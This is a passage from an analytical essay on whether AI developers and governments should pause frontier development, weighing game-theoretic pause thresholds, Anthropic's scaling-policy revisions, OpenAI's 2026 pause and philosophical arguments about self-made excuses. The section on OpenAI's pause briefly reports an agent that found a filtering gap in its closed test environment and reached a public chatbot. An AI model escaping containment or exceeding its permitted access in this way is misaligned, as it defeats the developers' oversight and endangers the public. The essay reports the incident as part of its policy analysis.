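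Both calculations assume that A makes the world safer by building alongside B. If competition raised the risk with both building to 21%, A should stop whatever B did, and it shouldn't resume after a failed pause. If competition raised the risk only to 18%, a permanent stop would be justified only if p were above 2/19, or about 11%. So two people who agree about what B would do can still disagree about whether A should stop, if their estimates of how much competition adds to the risk differ by a few percentage points.

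Real developers have more than one rival. If A had three, each with the same independent chance of following, and A's stop were useless unless all three followed, that chance would have to be about 64% to justify a permanent stop and about 41% to justify a trial pause. These figures are probably too high, because the rivals watch one another and a government could stop several of them at once. Even so, a real company faces a harder problem than A does with one rival.

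### Irving's conditional pause

Irving defends a pause of the second kind. A frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research. This might cover only its large training runs, or its small-scale capability work too. The company defines the pause around its own existing teams, which is much easier than finding a definition that every company can accept, and offers to adapt and strengthen the definition later with other companies and countries. Its staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs, and the company resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

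These details should limit the losses from failure. The company can restart quickly because it still has its researchers, its products still bring in money, and it will have done some extra alignment work. But it will have lost time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for that reason. A three-month pause could therefore use up a company's whole lead over its American rivals, and half of a six-month lead over Chinese ones. One point of risk may be too low an estimate of the loss for a company whose whole case for building rests on its lead. The lost months might also have been worth more later, when models are more dangerous.

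B may be more likely to join a conditional pause than a permanent stop. Suppose B wants to win and has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs described earlier. If A stops for good, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it races. If A will resume unless B stops, B can expect only 2 by racing, plus whatever it gains during the pause, and still gets 3 by holding back. So a conditional pause gives even a selfish rival a reason to join, provided the rival can't gain much during the pause and believes A would otherwise resume.

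But B might wait out a short pause, or doubt that A is serious when A is giving up so little. If the trial pause has a 10% chance of working, its expected risk is 14.5%, and a permanent stop is better only if B is more than 29% likely to follow it.

A permanent stop also can't be repeated. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, calls a unilateral pause a one-time, irreversible move that is very unlikely to lead to a global one. If so, a company that stops when p is 10% can't stop again after an accident raises p to 40%. Irving's company could try again, though rivals might take its second pause less seriously.

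Someone replying in the same discussion doubts that Anthropic would solve alignment in time when whoever overtook it could not. This is more an objection to the 20% figure than to p. If B alone carried a risk of 16%, because its chances of success were close to A's, a permanent stop would only require p to be above 1/15.

A conditional pause is less risky for a company than a plain one, but Irving denies that it is strictly easier to accept. The company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and how they would respond, and he says companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

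His own proposal has this problem too. Suppose B cancels its largest training run but continues with small experiments, or stops and says it had planned to anyway. A has to decide whether B has followed. If A wrongly resumed half the time when B really had stopped, it would lose half its chances of a joint stop, and the pause would be worthwhile only if p were above 2/15, or about 13%. If A made the opposite mistake and stayed out while B secretly kept building, the risk would be 20% instead of 16%. Ambiguity therefore makes a conditional pause less attractive, but only severe ambiguity would make a permanent stop look better.

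### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified AI race to find out how competitors respond to each other. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the more likely she was to suffer a setback if she won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

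The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe any less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The more interesting findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 later decisions by 338 participants:

- In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if her opponent had just chosen it.
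- If both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead reduced her odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant.
- Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later.

If companies behaved similarly, restraint by A would make restraint by B more likely. A's stop would also put B further ahead, and B might then take more care. The 20% figure for B alone would then be too high, and if greater care brought it below 15%, A's stop would reduce the risk even if B never stopped. But the second finding comes from players who had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply a small effect in the other direction, so a leader that is already acting unsafely might not take more care. A failed pause would also leave A behind, and players who were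 behind chose Unsafe more often, which is another reason to suspect that the harm from a failed pause would exceed one point.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled which strategies would spread if players copied successful ones. When the maximum risk was 10%, the model mostly favored always choosing Unsafe. When it was 90%, the model favored starting with Safe and then responding to the opponent's last move, which is roughly how a conditional pause works. So such a pause may be more likely to work when reckless building is likely to hurt the company that does it.

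The experiment can't supply a value for p. Nobody in it could stop, since even a Safe player kept moving forward. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. The opponents also chose freely, so part of the pattern might have a cause other than one player's influence on the other. Unlike a player in the experiment, a company has a board and investors, and it may have months to think about its next move. A government also has to think about war and elections, so the results apply less well to states than to companies.

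### The argument that restraint can spread

*Against racing to AGI* offers an argument about p but no measurements of it. It says that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that cooperation and careful deterrence can make them less likely to. It counts an actor as racing only if the actor's decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching artificial general intelligence before others. The paper appeared in 2025 and took the view that a race in this sense had not yet begun, despite the talk of one.

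Their point about influence matters even if the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B is certain to race if A does. A gets 2 by racing. By holding back, A gets 3 if B also holds back and 0 if B races, so holding back is better when B has more than a two-thirds chance of following. Racing is better for A whatever B does only if A's choice has no effect on B's. The paper warns that its payoffs only rank the outcomes, so the two-thirds threshold is an illustration rather than an estimate.

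The argument is mainly about states and their own interests. It applies fairly well to the United States and China, which can offer each other agreements or threaten each other with consequences. A company has much less leverage over a foreign state, though it can influence other companies through recruitment, publicity and the evidence it shares. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If they are right, each government would have a selfish reason to join a pause, but it could still wait for the other to go first.

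### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The reason was a security incident in which, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an agent in a closed test environment found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25 and kept ChatGPT and its other public services running. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

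No rival is known to have stopped because OpenAI did. On September 28, Beaumont described a broad industry push to slow down, but named no other company that had halted training. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability, frozen the setup of some of its training environments and suspended nonessential training. But 北京商报 presents these steps as a response to Anthropic's own incidents, found when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in July and August, so they are not evidence that Anthropic was following OpenAI.

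Someone who thinks p is low might say that she expected this. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had asked anyone to follow. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* likewise attributes the resumption to stronger containment. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's earlier slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking. The length of the pause and of the slowdown did not depend on what rivals did, so a rival had no reason to think that joining would extend either one.

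Rivals also had little time to respond, since the pause ended six days after it was announced. And they may not have believed the announcement. Experts interviewed by the Russian station BFM.ru for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI was prepared to give its competitors time, and thought the decision might be partly public relations. Rivals might respond differently to a conditional pause that outsiders could check, with a stated condition and several months to meet it.

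If Anthropic had stopped all frontier training that week, it would have been hard to tell whether it was following OpenAI or dealing with problems of its own. Крылова (2026), in *Axios*, reports that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI and outside security experts were investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI incidents. Irving's doubt about ambiguous evidence applies to this kind of situation.

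The pause shows that a leading company can halt its most advanced training and resume within two weeks. That is some evidence against the view that any unilateral pause is irreversible, although a pause of several months would be a much harder test. There is also some reason to think OpenAI would respond if a competitor paused and invited it to join. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for slowing frontier development through collective action among the leading companies and government measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier. But a company that favors collective action can also cite the lack of it as a reason not to pause.

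The episode is even weaker evidence about states. No government stopped anything, and a government considering a pause would be watching another government, not OpenAI.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A and B may both be building only because each expects the other to, like the two developers who were each 70% sure that the other would build. A year later, each has a record that seems to prove its forecast right.

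A can't learn from a record like this whether B would stop if A did. B might be a follower, which builds only while A does, or a determined racer, which would build regardless, and either would build while A is building. If A started out thinking there was a 30% chance that B was a follower, it should still think so after watching B build for ten years. On the original figures, a 30% chance is enough to make stopping safer than building, but A could easily have mistaken those ten years for proof that B would never stop.

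Other evidence can help, such as what B says in private, how much it stands to gain by winning and how it has responded to smaller slowdowns. Some of that evidence will suggest that B is a racer. If B is a racer, A's forecast isn't self-fulfilling, because B wouldn't stop even if A were more optimistic.

States can get stuck in the same way. International relations scholars speak of a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, the second state responds, and both end up worse off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of an intense security dilemma over AI. An AI system's capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles a state has, so two governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet appear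 bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, an American government that races because it expects China to race could provoke China into doing so.

What leaders say in public can have the same effect. Condon reports that in late September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to keep that lead. A Chinese official who had hoped for restraint would then have good reason to expect less of it. If China sped up in response, American officials could cite that as a reason to keep going.

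A conditional pause by a government might lead rivals to slow down too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he doesn't expect a domestic slowdown to be enough.

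The US government is better placed to try this than a company because it could stop every American developer at once. China would then be the main rival that had to follow, so the odds would be closer to those in the two-developer case. The pause would also produce evidence that neither side can get while both are building. If China kept going, the people who now say it would never follow would have a much stronger case.

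## Whether a developer would keep its own promise to stop

A developer that plans to build now and pause later needs to predict its own conduct as well as its rivals'. Alexander (2026) explains in *Against SURA* that careful companies following Plan C would pause late so that AI systems on the brink of superintelligence could help them with alignment research. He calls the plan dangerous and says it needs people to make sure that these companies "will burn their lead when the time comes", meaning that they spend it on safety while their rivals catch up.

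In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers much the same plan from Anthropic's behavior. Amodei rejects that description, but his case for building also relies on a promise that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The developer as Procrastinate

Suppose a careful developer faces one rival, which will build whatever happens. The developer's illustrative estimates are:

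| What the developer does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Enters the race and pauses as promised | 10% |
| Stays out while the rival builds alone | 20% |
| Enters and fails to pause | 25% |

These options rank in the same order as Professor Procrastinate's. Entering and pausing is like agreeing and writing the review, staying out is like declining, and entering without pausing is like agreeing and writing nothing. Entering without pausing is worse than staying out because the developer speeds up the race and takes no more care than its rival.

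A possibilist says the developer ought to enter, since the best thing it can do is enter and pause. An actualist who is sure that it wouldn't pause says it ought to stay out. If there is a chance r that it would keep its promise, the risk from entering is

10r + 25(1 − r) = 25 − 15r percent,

which is below 20% when r is above 1/3.

The earlier example of two careful developers put the risk at 15% if both build, which corresponds to an r of 2/3 on the present figures. Someone who thinks r is only 1/2 should put the risk at 17.5%. A permanent stop is then safer than building if the rival has more than about a 13% chance of following it, compared with 26% before. So a developer that becomes less sure it would keep its own promise to stop has more reason to stop permanently, even if its opinion of its rival hasn't changed.

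The threshold of 1/3 also depends on how bad a broken promise would be. It would fall to 1/11 if entering and failing to pause carried a 21% risk, and rise to 2/3 if that risk were 40%.

Honesty isn't enough to make r high. Procrastinate knows when her review is due, but a developer has to notice that its AI is becoming dangerous, still have a lead at that point, and then choose to use that lead for safety. Suppose it has an 80% chance of noticing, a 60% chance of having a lead if it notices, and an 80% chance of using the lead if it has one. Then r is about 38%, which is barely enough.

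### Two standards

A chief executive might say that her company has to build because its rivals could stop but won't, and that her company will stop when building becomes too dangerous. She treats both predictions as certain, but the pressures that make her sure about her rivals, such as investors and the fear of being overtaken, affect her company too. If she wouldn't rely on the same promise from a rival, she has reason to doubt her own.

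She could reply that she controls her own conduct and not her rivals'. This distinction is principled, and ordinary possibilists make it too. But it shows only that her company can pause. If the company wouldn't pause, possibilism still implies that it should enter, and the risk to everyone is 25% instead of 20%. The worst-outcome objection applies here too, but now the people who would suffer from the agent's weakness include nearly everyone alive.

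She also probably doesn't control today whether the company will pause later. Other executives may be in charge by then, and they will answer to shareholders who never made the promise. In that respect the company's later conduct is a little like a rival's. But she can influence her successors in ways she can't influence a rival, for example by choosing directors or signing contracts that outlast her.

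Her successors will also be able to use her argument. At the dangerous point, rivals will presumably still be building, and someone will say that the company should continue because otherwise a less careful developer will get there first. Plan C addresses this by having the pause last only as long as the lead, so that pausing doesn't let anyone overtake. But the company won't know exactly how close its rivals are, and if it fears losing more than resuming too soon, it will tend to resume too soon.

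Securitism counts only courses of action an agent can now make sure of, which helps to determine when the chief executive's defense works. If her company can bind itself now, "bind ourselves, enter and pause" is one of its options, and on these figures the best one. The company can't use the 10% figure to justify entering without binding itself, because that isn't part of this course. If the company can do nothing now to secure the pause, its best option is to stay out.

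A probabilist would not require certainty. If r is 25%, entering carries a 21.25% risk, and the company should stay out. If some arrangement would raise r to 50%, the company should enter with that arrangement in place, because the risk would then be 17.5%.

The chief executive can avoid the charge of double standards if she uses evidence to predict how both her company and its rivals will act. If her company has kept promises against its own interest and its rivals haven't, she would have good reason to expect more from it.

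### What companies have promised

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In early versions, it committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, acknowledges that this commitment applied whatever other developers did. The new version replaced the commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

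Anthropic's stated reason is close to the actualist argument for building. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the commitment before facing that situation.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mostly concerned chemical and biological weapons.

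Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises to delay development in two situations:

1. Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
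2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

The first promise is roughly the pause in Plan C. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they argue for building. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

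Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. The post also admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

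If the defense is right, Anthropic didn't break a promise, but its early policy never bound it. The current policy doesn't bind it either. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, the board can approve it after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic can publish it on the day it takes effect. Such a policy is more like Procrastinate's resolution to write the review than a contract to write it.

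*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That seems right, and a narrow promise that a company means is more useful for forecasting than a broad, insincere one. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

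OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals did. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

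### Promises kept so far

There is also evidence that Anthropic does what it says. In February it set a goal of building a method that could find ways around its safeguards at least as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, almost three months early. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported only minor lapses, such as completing a set of tests three days late. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei promised in September.

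However, keeping these promises didn't require Anthropic to give up much of its lead. Amodei says it has also given up much of its lead, and has sometimes given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the record is mixed, because Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

The new waiting period is probably the best small-scale test. Amodei recommends a law that would stop companies from using a new frontier model to improve later ones for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies, including from investors who want new models. Anthropic's shares had begun trading earlier that month.

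Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control, its 14-day waits would total only 84 days. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Lifland is more positive. He estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. But he thinks the six-week delay in training the next model will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because other research continues.

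So Anthropic is willing to restrain itself somewhat when its rivals don't, but its six-week delay is less than a quarter of the shortest period it recommends for everyone. This is only one case, but it suggests that Anthropic's view of how much caution AI requires is a poor guide to how much caution it will exercise alone. Another test will come in January, since Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

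### Recognizing the point, and having a lead to use

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met one of its own danger thresholds. Roughly, a company meets this threshold when AI is improving twice as fast as it otherwise would, probably because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to speed up further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold. In the same series of filings, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

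Outsiders found the threshold hard to apply too. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from the unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't. Anthropic has also changed the definition more than once. Version 3.4 makes clear that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic gives a reason for this, but a promise to pause at a dangerous point is weaker if the company making it can redefine that point.

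Anthropic says it has met this threshold, which is how it defines a "highly capable" model, but its written promise probably still doesn't require it to delay. The first promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that evidence would be hard to find. CA23 estimates that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than a month. Amodei is less pessimistic, but his view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart is hardly clear evidence of a safe lead.

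A short lead would also make a kept promise less valuable. Suppose a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 25% to 10%, with each month contributing equally. A one-month pause would then reduce it only to 23.75%, which is worse than the 20% risk from staying out. The developer would need a lead of more than four months to justify entering. The first month might reduce the risk more than later months, because the most obvious problems are the quickest to find, but a one-month pause would justify entering only if it reduced the risk by more than five points.

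Alexander's plan allows several careful companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the others lasts. If the two leading companies are a month apart and both are six months ahead of everyone else, they can pause together for about five or six months, while the leader alone could pause for only one. But each then depends on the other's promise as well as its own.

### Ways to bind a developer

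A company could adapt Immerman's suggestion for Procrastinate and agree to pay a penalty if outside judges found it had kept training past a set point. The penalty would have to be enormous, since the company might expect to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by continuing. Companies and their critics have mostly discussed outside scrutiny and law instead.

Embedded evaluators, who have roughly the access of employees, can see whether a company is approaching the dangerous point and whether it pauses as promised. This is better than relying on the company's own account, but evaluators can't stop a company from breaking its promise. They help to bind the company only if their speaking out would make it lose something, such as staff, customers or the goodwill of governments.

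Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers see everything except what the company has to withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish their concerns as long as they don't reveal confidential information. METR did this when it wrote that the public version of the August report understated how much progress had sped up. But Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on forecasts about future models. The November announcement rested on forecasts, so the public can't yet check its basis.

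Employees are another check, because a company can't easily hide a broken promise from people who know what it promised. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, though until July it promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. If careful employees resign, fewer people will be left to object. But those who stay help hold the company to its promise only if they would be willing to leave or speak out when it broke its word.

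Law could do more, because a government can stop a company that has changed its mind. Amodei wants the American government to be able to stop companies from releasing frontier models, or from training or using them internally, if the models pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects many disputes over how officials would use this power, but thinks it would be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks to the public. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Liability may deter companies from causing smaller accidents, but it can't do much to prevent a catastrophe after which no lawsuit would be possible.

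A law would also bind American rivals, so a company that paused would have less to fear from its closest competitors. That should make r higher than any private arrangement could. But Amodei's law is still a proposal, so a developer that enters now has to estimate r without it, then add only what the chance of the law passing in time justifies.

Developers could accept some of these checks before a law requires them. A company could give outside evaluators the power to halt a training run, or write the conditions for a pause into a contract that its board couldn't cancel alone. If it could do this but refuses, a securitist will compare it to the unwilling professor, who could make sure of writing the review but won't. The refusal also gives everyone else a reason to lower their estimate of r.

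## Whether those who help cause the failure may appeal to it

A company that could bind itself to pause but refuses helps cause its own failure to pause, and a government that won't negotiate helps prevent an agreement. Can either then cite the result as a reason to build risky AI?

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, examined arguments whose speakers make their own premises true. (He is not the Cohen who writes with Timmerman.) His clearest example is about a kidnapper:

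1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will not return this child unless its parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay him.

A friend could decently offer the parents this argument. Cohen thinks paying is often justified because so much is at stake, even though it might encourage more kidnapping. If the kidnapper offers the same argument, its premises are just as true and its conclusion follows just as well, but he should be ashamed to offer it because he makes the second premise true. Holding the child is a much worse wrong than talking about it, and telling the parents his terms may even help them, but the argument does nothing to justify his conduct.

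Cohen used the example to criticize a defense of inequality. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Defenders of the cut said that talented people would work harder at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit. Cohen doesn't dispute this. He imagines the rich telling the poor that if the tax went back up, the rich would work less and the poor would suffer. A poor person could ask why the rich would work less, since they would still be much better off than he is. Although the poor can take that choice as given, the rich can't answer that high rewards are necessary to help the poor, because the rich themselves make the rewards necessary by choosing to work less without them.

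From this Cohen draws what he calls the interpersonal test. An argument for a policy passes if it could still justify the policy when any member of a society said it to any other. "We should do A because they will do B" may justify doing A, but the justification is "comprehensive" only if they are also justified in doing B. Cohen noticed that British academics who wanted higher pay tended to warn that "academics" would go abroad, and avoided saying "we". Talk of an AI race can be convenient in the same way, because a speaker can say that the race will continue without mentioning that she is in it.

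The rich would have an answer if they were unable to work as hard at the higher tax rate. Cohen thinks they are mostly unwilling, and he doesn't count an inability that comes only from being used to high pay or feeling entitled to it. (He accepted Samuel Scheffler's criticism that he hadn't ruled out deeper limits on what motivates people.) By the same reasoning, a government can't excuse itself by saying it is unable to accept a tie with a rival if that inability comes only from being used to leading.

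### Governments and companies that cite the race

A government fails Cohen's test if it says "there will be no agreement, so we must get there first" while declining to seek one. President Trump has mostly not needed this argument, because he says openly that he wants to keep the American lead. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, after Chinese President Xi Jinping visited in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He came closer to making the argument just before their meeting, when he posted that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI should always be under human control (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to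 international oversight within a UN framework.

None of this shows that China would stop. But if an American official cited Chinese refusal as a reason to build, a Chinese official could fairly ask when the United States had made an offer. The American government could give the partial answer that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI that week, and that the Treasury secretary proposed that each notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. That is a real attempt at cooperation, though on something much smaller than a pause.

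Two sides can each use the argument against the other. Cohen imagines Soviet generals telling Lithuania's independence movement to give up or the army will intervene and many people will die. The Lithuanians can reply that they will persist even if the army intervenes, that many people will then die, and that the army should therefore stay away. If both sides accept that they owe each other a justification, each has to show that the other's second premise ought to be false, whether or not it is true. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says that each government sees the other as the problem. Even if both are right, that would not justify either government's own refusal to cooperate.

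The White House and the AI companies are in a similar standoff. 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in September that a company that thinks its technology is unsafe can simply stop, without anyone forcing it to. The companies say they need governments to coordinate a slowdown. Kratsios is right that a company can stop, but it can reply that stopping alone might leave a less careful rival in the lead. The government can't use that argument to justify letting its own companies continue, because it could stop all of them at once.

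The test is harder to apply to a company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei warned of a race to the bottom while his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks the concern is genuine but secondary to Amodei's commercial ambitions. Still, unlike the kidnapper, who makes his premise true by himself, Anthropic doesn't make the race happen alone. Cohen considers a member of a large band of kidnappers, who could truthfully say that changing his mind would make little difference. He may be less responsible than a lone kidnapper, but Cohen denies that this makes his conduct justifiable.

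A careful developer goes further and claims that its presence makes things better. Suppose one member of the band stays only to make sure that the child gets food and medicine, and someone crueler would replace him if he left. He can tell the parents so without shame, since he is relying on what the others would do. But his argument justifies only what he does for the child, so it doesn't cover keeping a share of the ransom or helping to plan the next kidnapping, unless the others would throw him out for refusing.

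A developer can likewise cite its rivals to justify only as much building as reduces the risk. The developer itself partly causes the risk from speeding everyone up (s in the earlier model). If it releases an AI model early to please investors and its rivals hurry to catch up, it can't treat their hurry as an outside fact that justifies its next early release.

### The sweatshop owner

Business ethicists have a similar dispute about sweatshops. Faraci, in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, describes an owner who offers a worker a full-time job that doesn't pay enough to live on. The owner could pay more and still profit, but the job is the worker's best option. People who defend such owners often rely on the nonworseness claim, which is that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than leaving him alone if both sides consent, both benefit and nobody else suffers. On this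 view, if the owner may leave the worker unemployed, he may also hire him at that wage.

In *Sweatshops and Free Action*, Timmerman and Zakhem (2020) argue that this defense is actualist in spirit, because it compares the low wage with what the worker would otherwise get. Critics who say that the owner exploits the worker are closer to possibilism, because they compare the low wage with what the owner could pay. In Timmerman and Zakhem's example, Eddie is opening a T-shirt factory. It would be best if he paid a high wage and kept the factory open as long as it was profitable. But if he paid a high wage, he would get annoyed at the lost profit and close the factory after six months, whatever he intends today. His workers would have taken on debts by then, and would end up worse off than if he had never hired them. If he paid a low wage, he would keep the factory open, which is the second-best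 outcome. An actualist says he ought to pay the low wage, and a possibilist says he ought to pay the high one.

Timmerman and Zakhem reject both answers, using the worst-outcome and excuse objections. Possibilism implies that Eddie ought to pay the minimum acceptable wage even if paying one cent less would keep the factory open and paying the full amount would ruin everyone he employs. Actualism excuses him from agreeing to life-saving improvements that cost pennies a month if he would angrily cancel them. Powell and Zwolinski, who defend sweatshops, discuss a man in a boat who will let a swimmer drown unless she pays him $10,000. Timmerman and Zakhem think actualism implies that he ought to demand the money if he would otherwise leave her to drown. Powell and Zwolinski say that he ought to rescue her, but Timmerman and Zakhem think this is hard to reconcile with how Powell and Zwolinski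 defend sweatshops.

The paper favors the single-obligation hybrid view. Eddie acts wrongly if he pays the low wage, and people can blame him for it. But he also has most practical moral reason to pay it, because otherwise he would do something worse. Consumers may buy his shirts, since they can't make him pay more, and outsiders shouldn't shut his factory if this would leave the workers worse off.

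The nonworseness claim doesn't help an AI developer, because it covers only dealings that harm nobody else, and building risky AI endangers billions of people who have no dealings with the developer. The hybrid verdict is more useful, but it applies only when the developer's own failings make the better option unavailable. A company is in Eddie's position if it says that it would abandon its safety work once a slowdown had cost it enough revenue. It might then have most reason to keep building, and still be doing wrong. A company that expects a careless rival to take the lead is making a different claim, because the failing would be the rival's. Timmerman and Zakhem mention a firm that pays well and loses its market to more exploitative firms, and they treat this as a further question about collective action.

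### From the employee to all the states together

*The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Dangers of Theoretical Oversimplification* reports that much of the recent literature presumes that people who do something and outsiders who could prevent it have matching obligations. Timmerman and Zakhem don't accept this, because what someone may take as given depends on what she controls. Their reason also applies to AI.

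| Who is deciding | What they may take as given | What they must justify |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher | Her company's plans | Her own work, and whether she objects |
| A company's board | What rivals and governments will do | Its own building, and how far it speeds up others |
| A government | What other governments will do | Its own policy, including what it lets its companies build |
| All the governments together | Technical limits, such as what inspectors can detect | Their failure to agree |

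A researcher can therefore say "the company will train this model whether or not I help", but her chief executive can't. The researcher can't say it either if she is deciding together with most of her colleagues.

In the example of the two careful developers, A can take it as given that B will build, and B can do the same about A. But together they can't take it as given that both will build, because that is what they are deciding. So each can have a good reason to build although the pair has none, much as Dietz concluded about groups whose members each respond correctly to the others. If every company and every government makes the same sound argument, together they show only that each would need the others in order to stop the race, not that the race is justified.

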